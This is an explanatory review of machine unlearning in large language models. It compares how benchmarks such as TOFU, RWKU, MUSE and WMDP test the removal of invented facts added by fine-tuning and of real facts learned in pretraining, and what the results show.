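# Unlearning invented facts added by fine-tuning and real facts learned in pretraining

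## What is being removed, and what "easier to remove" can mean

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or facts. Interest in unlearning for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, comes mostly from privacy, copyright and safety. Someone who appears on a few web pages may not want a chatbot to answer questions about them, and a developer may want to remove knowledge that would help a user make a biological weapon. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point to laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. Retraining the model without the data would work, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request, so researchers have developed procedures that alter the trained model instead.

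To test whether an unlearning procedure works, researchers need to know what the model had learned beforehand. Many therefore invent people, briefly fine-tune a model on facts about them, and then try to remove those facts. But models learn the facts that people usually want removed much earlier, during pretraining on web text. There are reasons to suspect that the invented facts are easier to remove, but "easier" can mean several things, and the two kinds of fact differ in more than one way.

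### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's numerical weights so that it predicts a large body of text well, typically trillions of tokens from the web. Pretrained facts are those the model learns at this stage. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller dataset, changing the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$ by $\Delta\Phi$ to give $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. Injected facts are those that researchers add by fine-tuning in order to remove them later. Invented facts are about people or things that do not exist, whether the model learns them in pretraining or fine-tuning.

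Full fine-tuning can move every weight in the model. A cheaper and very common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

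Hu and colleagues also note that subtracting $BA$ gives back $W_0$ exactly, which they meant as a convenience for switching between tasks. Anyone who injected facts with LoRA and kept the two small matrices can use the same subtraction to remove those facts perfectly, though this also removes everything else the fine-tuning taught. After full fine-tuning, restoring a saved copy of the old weights has the same effect. Pretrained facts can't be removed this way, because no earlier version of the model had learned everything except those facts.

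### What unlearning aims at

The usual formal description splits the training data into a forget set, which specifies what to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model must keep. Ideally, the unlearned model would match a reference model trained on the retain set alone. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that language models generally cannot be held to this standard, because the training data are too large to retrain on and outside auditors often cannot see them. The field therefore uses a looser goal, that the model should lose the forget-set content and keep everything else.

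For real topics, it is often unclear what the forget set should include. Qiu and colleagues ask whether a request to unlearn the Harry Potter books also covers information about them on wikis and blogs. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises a related concern that evaluations implicitly assume the forget and retain sets are disjoint and independent. If they are not, unlearning the forget set may damage knowledge of the retain set, and later training on the retain set may bring the forgotten facts back.

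Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter standard. They ask whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 (it was 1948). If unlearning has truly removed the answer, then the final weights should look no different, apart from random variation, than they would have looked in a world where the answer was 1949. Writing $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is that the mutual information between the result and the answer is zero:

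$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

A model can refuse a question or answer it wrongly and still fail this condition. In that case the method has hidden the fact without removing it. The condition makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

### The main methods

Most unlearning methods are forms of fine-tuning that differ mainly in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In ordinary training, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text. $L_F$ is the average of this loss over the forget set, and $L_R$ is the average over the retain set.

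Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set by minimizing $-L_F$, which has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the weight updates stay the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer, so the weights keep moving away from their starting values at a steady rate. In their language-model experiments, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its output became gibberish.

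Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L_F + \alpha L_R$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) also tested a variant that replaces $L_R$ with a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the model's predictions on retain-set text drift from those it made before unlearning. It therefore preserves the original model's predictions on that text, including any mistakes, whereas gradient difference rewards correct answers.

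Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to stop the collapse. It borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but keeps only the worse ones, and the forget set supplies them. If $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer and $\pi_0$ is the probability before unlearning, the loss is the forget-set average of

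$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This expression cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_0^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18, so training mostly leaves it alone. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

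A more direct method is to train the model to answer "I don't know". Maini and colleagues kept the forget-set questions, replaced each answer with one of about a hundred versions of that phrase, and minimized the ordinary loss on these pairs plus $L_R$. This loss lowers the probability of the original answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of the new one.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

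$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the average activation at one chosen layer for text $x$, $h_0(x)$ is the same quantity in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes forget-set activations toward this random vector, and the second keeps retain-set activations close to their original values. Dang and colleagues argue that RMU models give wrong or nonsensical answers on the forgotten subject because the later layers receive this noise and produce low-confidence, partly random predictions.

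Many studies score the model's answers with ROUGE-L. In the recall form that Maini and colleagues use, it measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) interprets low scores on the forget set as effective unlearning and high scores on neighboring knowledge as a sign that it survived, which is the usual reading. But a wrong answer can still score high. If the reference is "She was born in Lisbon in 1961" and the model answers "She was born in Porto in 1961," six of the seven words match and the score is 0.86. A model can also score well above zero on people it has never encountered. Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about the invented authors in *TOFU* before it was trained on them.

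### Two factors that usually change together

A fact may be invented or real, and a model may learn it in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Researchers have tested unlearning on all four combinations. *TOFU* uses facts about fictitious authors, which models first learn in fine-tuning. *RWKU* (2024) targets facts about 200 famous people from Wikipedia that models learned in pretraining. *MUSE* (2024) includes real news text, which researchers add to the model by fine-tuning before removing it. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) uses small models trained from scratch on invented biographies.

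| | Learned in fine-tuning | Learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented content** | Fictitious authors (Maini and colleagues) | Biographies of nonexistent people, placed in the pretraining data (Krishnan and colleagues) |
| **Real content** | News articles (*MUSE*) | Celebrities (*RWKU*) |

Qiu and colleagues list 18 unlearning benchmarks. Seven skip the fine-tuning step, and all of these use real content. Of the eleven that fine-tune first, three use only invented content, five use only real content and three use a mixture. No benchmark in the list covers invented facts that a model learned in pretraining.

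The cell for real content learned in fine-tuning can also include material that was not new to the model, since its pretraining data may have contained a well-known book or text about it. Fine-tuning is then a second exposure. The instructions for writing *MUSE*'s questions partly address this by ruling out any question that common knowledge alone could answer.

The most natural comparison, fictitious authors against celebrities, changes both whether the people are real and when the model learned about them. If the fictitious authors prove easier to remove, the reason could be that they are invented and have few ties to anything else the model has learned, or that they were learned late, through a small and recent change to the weights. The comparison does not distinguish these explanations. Frequency also differs, because celebrities appear in a great many documents. Maini and colleagues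 say they had in mind a private individual with a single Wikipedia article, who is more likely than a pop star to ask for deletion. Separating the factors requires a comparison within one row or column of the table, such as between invented people learned in pretraining and invented people learned in fine-tuning.

### Four senses of "easier to remove"

In the simplest sense, a fact is easier to remove if it disappears in fewer training steps. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this in models that handle both images and text by tracking performance on the forget set over successive passes through the data. The speed depends on the size of each step, so a fair comparison needs the same settings for both kinds of fact, and even then the choice of settings can affect the result. When Chew and colleagues compared unlearning methods, RMU clearly beat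 the KL variant at one shared learning rate but lost to it by a wide margin at a rate five times higher. The result also depends on the test questions, because a model may fail on the exact examples used for unlearning and still recognize the same landmark in a new photograph.

"Easier to remove" can also mean that removal causes less collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that unlearning was supposed to leave alone. Chew and colleagues measure this by fixing how far performance on the target must fall, then recording how far performance on other, held-out concepts falls with it, which they call the retention cost. Fixing the amount of forgetting is important because a method that barely affects the target will usually do little harm elsewhere.

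Facts may also be easier to remove in the sense that less of them comes back afterwards. Deeb and Roger retrain the unlearned model on some of the removed facts and check whether other, independent ones return. Their recovery rate is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

with both accuracies taken on facts that the retraining left out. If the unlearned model reaches 70% and the original 80%, the recovery rate is 87.5%, and most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

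Other researchers instead measure how much training a model needs to relearn the information. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, count how many tokens of medical text a model needs in fine-tuning before it predicts such text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. Deeb and Roger object to such measures because nobody knows how many steps of relearning should count as proof that the information was really gone. Some methods aim specifically to make fine-tuning slower.

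The last sense is a closer match to the reference model. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues divide the probability the model assigns to wrong answers by the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one. They then test statistically whether these ratios follow the same distribution in the unlearned and reference models. Zhang and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting, since the difference between the two models is then not statistically significant. Building a reference model requires one more fine-tuning run for injected facts, but would require another pretraining run for pretrained facts. This comparison is therefore rarely possible for the facts people care about most, except in small models trained from scratch.

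Facts can be easier to remove in one of these four senses but not in another. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the invented authors, the match to the reference model was best at the sixth gradient step and then worsened drastically. Lowering the probability of the old answers further made the model less like one that had never seen them. Studies of injected and pretrained facts have mostly measured one or two of these senses each, so two papers that both report "easier" removal may have measured different things.

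### External validity

External validity is the extent to which a result found in a test setting holds in the setting people care about. Suppose a method removes twenty fictitious authors from a model that was recently fine-tuned on them, without harming the model's other answers. The test has good external validity for removing facts learned in pretraining if the method can also remove a real local politician whom the model learned about from scattered web pages, without erasing much of what it learned about the town's history.

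Whether a test should target injected or pretrained facts depends on its purpose. *PULSE* (2025), another benchmark for models that handle images, includes pretrained targets because real requests may concern knowledge from pretraining, which may be harder or easier to remove than fine-tuned knowledge. Some real requests do concern fine-tuned knowledge, though. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) describes an organization that customizes a model with proprietary data and later needs to delete some sensitive information. For that organization, a test on injected facts is fairly close to the real task, even if the people in the test are invented.

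## How tests with invented facts and tests with real facts are built

The best-known test on invented facts is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues released in January 2024. RWKU, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, followed in June and tests unlearning of real facts about celebrities. Researchers using TOFU have every sentence that taught the model the invented facts, along with a reference model that never saw those sentences. Nobody can list all the documents from which a model learned about Stephen King, so researchers using RWKU have neither. Most of the other differences between the two tests follow from this difference in what researchers have.

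### How TOFU teaches a model about people who do not exist

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, for a total of 4,000 pairs. In a trial run with 50 authors, most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles were full of words like "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model could guess many such facts without having read them. The final prompt therefore specified each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations, and it supplied words for the book titles from a dataset of real books.

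Maini and colleagues then taught these facts to two existing models, Llama-2-7B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5, by fine-tuning them on all 4,000 pairs for five passes. They used each question as the prompt and computed the loss only on the answer. Llama's ROUGE-L score on the answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98, and Phi's rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Unlearning starts from these fine-tuned models.

TOFU has three levels of difficulty, in which the method must remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people, covered by 40, 200 or 400 questions). The method receives the exact pairs to forget and the exact pairs to keep, and its computation may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set. For each level, Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the remaining authors alone, to serve as the reference model. The reference model and the model under test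 have the same pretraining and were trained on the same remaining authors, so they differ only in their exposure to the forget set.

### Truth ratio and forget quality

Maini and colleagues call their ratio of wrong-answer to right-answer probabilities the truth ratio. For a question $q$, GPT-4 writes a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $w_1, \dots, w_5$ in a similar form. One correct paraphrase in the dataset is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong version replaces the genre with "Romance". The truth ratio is

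$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, since long answers would otherwise always look unlikely. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training answer unusually probable. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still favors the truth, even if its most likely answer is now a refusal or an error. A ratio near 1 means that it has no clear preference.

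Each model yields one ratio per forget-set question. Maini and colleagues compare the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If $F_U(x)$ is the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ is the same share for the reference model, the gap is

$$D = \max_x \lvert F_U(x) - F_R(x) \rvert$$

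With $n$ questions, their formula gives a p-value of $p = 2e^{-nD^2}$, capped at 1. This p-value is the forget quality. A value below the usual threshold of 0.05 means the test distinguishes the two models.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the forget set covers a single author, Ilse Varga, who writes crime novels. When asked about her genre, the fine-tuned model gives the correct paraphrase a per-token probability of 0.50 and the wrong answers an average of 0.10, so the truth ratio is 0.2. After unlearning, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.16, and the ratio is 0.8. The reference model, which was never trained on text about Varga, gives 0.20 and 0.18, for a ratio of 0.9.

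Across all 20 questions about her, 17 of the ratios are at most 0.5 before unlearning, compared with 3 for the reference model. If the distributions are furthest apart at 0.5, then $D = 0.7$ and $p = 2e^{-9.8}$, or about 0.0001. After unlearning, only 7 of the ratios are at most 0.5, so the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the forget quality rises to $2e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.90.

The result depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of 0.2 over 400 questions, the size of TOFU's largest forget set, would give a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A method can therefore pass on two authors and fail on twenty even if it matches the reference model equally well in both cases. The published figures show the same effect. Before any unlearning, Llama's forget quality was about 0.0005 on the 1% split and about $10^{-19}$ on the 10% split.

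Forget quality also depends on how closely a model resembles the reference model, so a model that never saw the invented authors can still score low. Maini and colleagues ran the test on the original Llama-2-7B, which had never seen any of them. It scored 0.165 on the 1% split, but 0.030 and 0.003 on the larger ones, both below the usual threshold. This is probably because the reference model was trained on about 180 or more similar authors and learned what answers about them tend to look like.

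### Model utility and the first results

TOFU uses a score called model utility to measure how well a model retains its other knowledge after unlearning. The model answers questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts about the world, three sets that are progressively further from the forget set. For each set, Maini and colleagues compute the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L and a version of the truth ratio for which higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single low number reduces it sharply. If eight of them are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.48.

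All four methods tested did badly. On the 1% split, model utility held up, but forget quality for Llama never exceeded 0.01. On the larger splits, some methods reached high forget quality, but only as utility fell sharply, and some models began to write gibberish after two passes through the forget set. Removing 5% of the authors with gradient difference lowered ROUGE-L most on the remaining fictitious authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. So removing invented people did some damage to pretrained knowledge, mainly of similar subjects.

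A model that produces gibberish can still score well on forget quality, a weakness Maini and colleagues acknowledge. The broken model may give right and wrong answers the same tiny probability, and its truth ratios can then match the reference model's. Only the low utility score shows that the model is broken, so forget quality and utility have to be read together.

Later methods soon did much better on the easiest split. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (June 2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for removing two authors.

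### What TOFU gains from invention, and what it leaves out

Because the authors are invented, the 4,000 pairs are the model's only training data about them. Training uses 20 pairs for every author, five times each, so differences in fame cannot explain why one author is harder to remove than another. Training the reference model also takes little compute, and Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards.

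TOFU tests the removal only of facts that the model learned in fine-tuning, which the TOFU paper calls a limitation "by design". It also provides complete forget and retain sets. In practice, someone would first have to find this material, and the paper says this is likely to be a serious challenge in itself. Methods must remove everything about a person, so TOFU does not test whether they can remove one answer and leave the rest.

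Maini and colleagues argue that if someone appears only a few times in the training data, as the people most likely to request deletion do, it should be possible to remove facts about that person without harming the model. TOFU cannot test this directly. Its invented people are also rare, but the model is trained on facts about them in a concentrated burst at the very end, while facts about a real private individual would be somewhere among trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

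### RWKU: removing celebrities

*RWKU* uses famous people as its targets because any mainstream open model should already have learned about them. The researchers took a list of the most famous people of all time from the polling company YouGov, matched the names to Wikipedia pages, and kept the 200 with the most page views. To check their choice, they measured how accurately several models could continue passages from these pages. The models did better on them than on less popular Wikipedia pages, pages too recent to have been in their training data, and ordinary web text.

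The unlearning method receives only the original model and a target, such as Stephen King, with a short description to avoid confusion with anyone of the same name. It receives no forget set or retain set, and *RWKU* gives several reasons for this. Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, and what a model has learned about a person may come from many documents that would be very hard to find. Collecting the sensitive text again for training could also leak it again. A small retain set might not represent everything the model should keep.

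Most methods still need some text to train on, so RWKU has the model write passages about the target before unlearning and uses these as the forget set. RWKU also tested the target's Wikipedia page as the forget set. With gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, both sources lowered the overall score on questions about the target from 79.6 to around 42 out of 100. But the Wikipedia text did more harm to related knowledge, where the score fell from 90.7 to 68.1, compared with 79.0 for the model's own text. RWKU suggests that a Wikipedia page contains a lot of irrelevant material, while the model's own writing is closer to what it has actually stored. The choice of forget set, which TOFU fixes in advance, therefore affects the outcome.

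RWKU tests forgetting with 13,131 prompts, of three kinds:

- 3,268 sentences from Wikipedia with a blank to fill in;
- 2,879 ordinary questions;
- 6,984 adversarial prompts, which try to draw out the answer by other means, such as asking in French, offering multiple-choice options, giving the model a role to play, or describing the target and asking for the name.

Varied test formats matter because a test made up only of direct questions can show nearly complete forgetting in a model that can still supply most of the facts. Training Llama-3-8B to reply "I do not know the answer" reduced its score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

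A further 11,379 prompts cover neighboring knowledge, which the researchers found by following links from each target's Wikipedia page. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Standard tests measure the model's general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

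These layers can show quite different amounts of damage. With NPO, the overall forget score on Llama-3-8B fell from 79.6 to 26.2. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, barely changed, from 65.7 to 64.8. But the score on neighboring facts dropped from 90.7 to 72.6, and the score on trivia questions from 53.5 to 41.2. These are averages over experiments that each removed knowledge about one person. When the researchers used gradient ascent to remove knowledge about 30 people at once, the model began to collapse.

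GPT-4 wrote RWKU's questions from Wikipedia pages, and the researchers kept only those that Llama-3-8B answered correctly. Manual checks found 99.1% of a sample to be accurate, but the questions cover only what one model could recall when asked in certain ways. Phi-3 Mini scored only 51.8 overall before any unlearning. It presumably had also learned facts about these people that Llama had not, and those facts are missing from the test.

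### Harry Potter and hazardous knowledge

In an earlier experiment on pretrained knowledge, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter series. They decided against plain gradient ascent, which would penalize the model for predicting the books' text, partly because many words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. Penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mainly damage its knowledge of how people introduce themselves. Instead, they estimated what a model not trained on the books would predict at each point, and trained Llama to make those predictions.

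The unlearning text contained 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million tokens of generated discussion about them. Unlearning took about one hour of GPU time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for Llama's pretraining. On 300 prompts designed to bring out knowledge of the series, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on common benchmarks dropped slightly.

Eldan and Russinovich still found a few leaks. For example, the model named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They had no access to Llama's original training data, and they suspected that the unlearning text was incomplete because it covered the books but not things like theme parks and merchandise. They published the model and invited others to look for more leaks. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) later showed that a model that had seemingly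 unlearned the series could explain who Harry Potter was when asked a simple question in Russian.

Eldan and Russinovich also ran their method on Phi-1.5. Its training data were entirely synthetic, so they first added the Harry Potter text to that data. Their paper is therefore an early test of unlearning real content both in a model that had already learned it (Llama) and in one to which they had added it (Phi). They describe the two results as very similar but give figures only for Llama, so the results can't be compared numerically.

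Other researchers have tried to remove knowledge of whole subjects. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) targeted knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing truly dangerous questions would itself help attackers, so experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy, covering material that is close to the dangerous knowledge or a step toward it. The goal is to lower a model's accuracy on these questions without lowering it on general tests like MMLU.

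Li and colleagues contrast their benchmark with earlier ones, including TOFU, whose targets they describe as artificially chosen. But their benchmark targets subjects, and it is harder to decide which facts belong to a subject than which belong to a person. Much of the knowledge that could be misused is also useful to defenders and ordinary scientists, particularly in cybersecurity, so someone has to decide which parts to remove. *RWKU* cites these unclear limits as a reason for targeting individuals.

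### MUSE: real text that the model learned late

*MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) also uses the Harry Potter books, but it adds them by fine-tuning ICLM-7B, a model whose pretraining data do not include them. Its second target is a collection of BBC news articles from after August 2023. For these it uses Llama-2-7B, which Meta released before the articles appeared.

The rest of the design is similar to TOFU's. One copy of the base model trains on the forget set and the retain set, and another trains on the retain set alone and serves as the reference model. For the books, the retain set is pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki, so the method has to remove the books while preserving facts about the same fictional world. The forget sets are much larger than TOFU's, with about 0.8 million tokens of news and 1.1 million tokens of books.

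MUSE therefore belongs with tests of real content learned in fine-tuning. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as continual pretraining, a common name for further training on running text, but it still comes after the original pretraining. A good score on MUSE's Harry Potter test shows that a method can remove novels that a model was recently trained on. Eldan and Russinovich instead worked with a model that had learned the series, and a great deal of discussion about it, during pretraining.

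ICLM-7B's training data may still include web pages that discuss the novels. It is less likely to cover the content of the news articles, because most of the events they describe took place after the model was trained.

### Judging success without a reference model or a full list of facts

The tests differ in what they give to the unlearning method and in what they accept as complete forgetting.

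| Test | What the method receives | What counts as complete forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU (Maini and colleagues) | The exact pairs to forget and to keep | Truth ratios like the reference model's |
| *MUSE* | The exact text to forget, and related text to keep | Scores like the reference model's |
| WMDP (Li and colleagues) | Papers and documents on the subject, and general text to keep | Accuracy no better than guessing |
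| Harry Potter (Eldan and Russinovich) | The books and generated text about them | No sign of familiarity with the series |
| *RWKU* | A name and a short description | No fixed level; lower scores are better |

It is hard to say how low a score should go without a reference model. In MUSE, the model trained on the news articles to be forgotten scored 63.9 out of 100 on questions about them, and the reference model scored 33.1. A model can get some credit from general knowledge and from overlap in wording. Gradient ascent alone reduced the score to zero, which would look like a perfect result without the reference score. It also reduced the score on the retain set to zero.

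A model that was never trained on a fact may still answer questions about it confidently. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives an example from TOFU about the parents of an invented Kuwaiti author. The original model correctly answers that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The reference model, which was never trained on text about the family, answers that they were a doctor and a military officer. If successful unlearning means matching the reference model, the unlearned model should also invent an answer confidently, and "I don't know" is a new behavior that the method has taught it.

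The same result can count as a success in a test without a reference model and as a failure in a test with one. *MUSE* and *RWKU* both use membership inference, which tries to detect whether a text was in the training data by checking how well the model predicts it. *RWKU* treats a higher loss on text about the target as better, with no upper limit, while *MUSE* treats an abnormally high loss as a failure because it is a sign that someone has tampered with the model's memory of that text. *MUSE* can identify an abnormally high loss because its reference model shows what a normal loss would be.

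For WMDP, Shkabrii and colleagues use 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, in place of a reference model. This is a reasonable target for a cautious developer. But a model that had never read the hazardous documents might score above 25% by using ordinary biology or computer science, so pushing accuracy down to 25% could also remove some of that knowledge.

Another workaround is to use a different model for comparison. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) tests unlearning on several models that learned about the series in pretraining and compares them with ICLM-7B, from MUSE, which was not trained on the books. ICLM's training also differs in other ways, so a gap between it and the other models may have nothing to do with Harry Potter. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoid this problem by pretraining pairs of models, one with planted biographies and one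 without.

When the target is a celebrity, the right reference model is unclear. Rezaei and colleagues distinguish removing a concept from removing the influence of particular documents, for which the standard is a model trained without those documents. A request to unlearn Stephen King is as unclear in scope as one to unlearn Harry Potter, and leaving out every page that mentions King would also remove much of what the model could learn about the film of *The Shining*, which it is supposed to keep under RWKU.

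The missing list of facts also makes it hard to confirm that a model has forgotten everything about a pretrained target. If a TOFU model fails all 20 questions about an author, both as written and paraphrased, there is little left to test. But a model that fails every RWKU question about Stephen King may have learned hundreds of other facts about him that the questions don't cover. A test on a pretrained target can show that some knowledge remains, as the question in Russian did, but a low score is weaker evidence than in TOFU that all of it is gone. Collateral damage is equally hard to measure in full, because nobody has a list of everything else the model had learned.

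### Use of the benchmarks in 2026

These tests date from 2023 and 2024, and many of the original experiments used models that are now far behind the best, but researchers still rely on the tests. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (October 2026), Belieni, Erthal and colleagues called both TOFU and RWKU standard benchmarks and used them to study unlearning requests that arrive one after another. A month later, Shkabrii and colleagues tested their new method on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) applied unlearning for WMDP directly to the pretrained models Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B.

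One reason for this persistence is probably that the tests require little computation. Shkabrii and colleagues tried about 2,400 combinations of methods and settings in roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, using a model with only one billion weights for TOFU. Unlearning knowledge from pretraining is also feasible to test on larger models when no reference model is needed. On Llama-3-70B, their method cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU accuracy went from 75.2% to 75.0%.

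## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of target

Four studies have applied the same unlearning methods to facts that a model learned in fine-tuning and to facts that it learned in pretraining. Three compare invented people or places with real ones, so the facts differ both in content and in when the model learned them. In the fourth, the researchers used only real facts that the model could already recall, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on them before trying to remove them. All four teams concluded that fine-tuned facts are more fragile or easier to remove. But they measured different things, and some of their results depend as much on how they trained the model as on the kind of fact.

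### Damage to other invented authors

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) made the earliest comparison, in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, five months after the release of TOFU, while studying how to remove everything a model has learned about one person. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, removed one, and measured how much the model's other answers worsened. The table gives ROUGE-L scores averaged over 20 such removals. "Refusal training" teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

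| Method | Other fictitious authors | Real authors | World facts | Trivia (the retain set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| KL variant | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

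Under every method, the score for the other fictitious authors fell the most. The gap is less consistent on other measures. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the correct answer by 21% for the other fictitious authors but by 33% for the trivia questions, which the model had learned to answer in pretraining. The very low score after refusal training overstates how much the model forgot. The model had begun to answer "I don't know" about authors it was supposed to remember, but it still gave their original answers an average probability of 0.72.

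To test whether injected facts are generally more fragile, Ma and colleagues ran a second experiment on the base version of Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned the model on the fictitious authors and removed 20 of them, one at a time. Separately, they removed 20 celebrities whom the model had learned about in pretraining. ChatGPT wrote the questions about the celebrities from Wikipedia, and the researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. Every target had 20 questions.

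When the target was a celebrity, the model's answers about other celebrities got worse by about as much as the rest of its knowledge did. When the target was a fictitious author, gradient difference, the KL variant and refusal training all damaged knowledge of the other fictitious authors more than pretrained knowledge. Ma and colleagues concluded that knowledge from fine-tuning is more vulnerable.

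Removing one injected author easily damages what the model learned about the other injected authors, while pretrained knowledge is damaged less. In this sense, an injected author is harder to separate from the others, which is a different finding from the target itself being easier to remove.

The retain set may explain part of the result. It consisted of trivia questions, so it helped to preserve knowledge from pretraining but contained nothing about the other fictitious authors. Gradient ascent, the only method without a retain set, did no extra damage to knowledge of those authors in the second experiment. But neither did NPO, which used the trivia questions, so the retain set can't be the whole explanation. TOFU's fictitious authors also probably resemble one another more than celebrities do, since GPT-4 wrote all their biographies from the same template.

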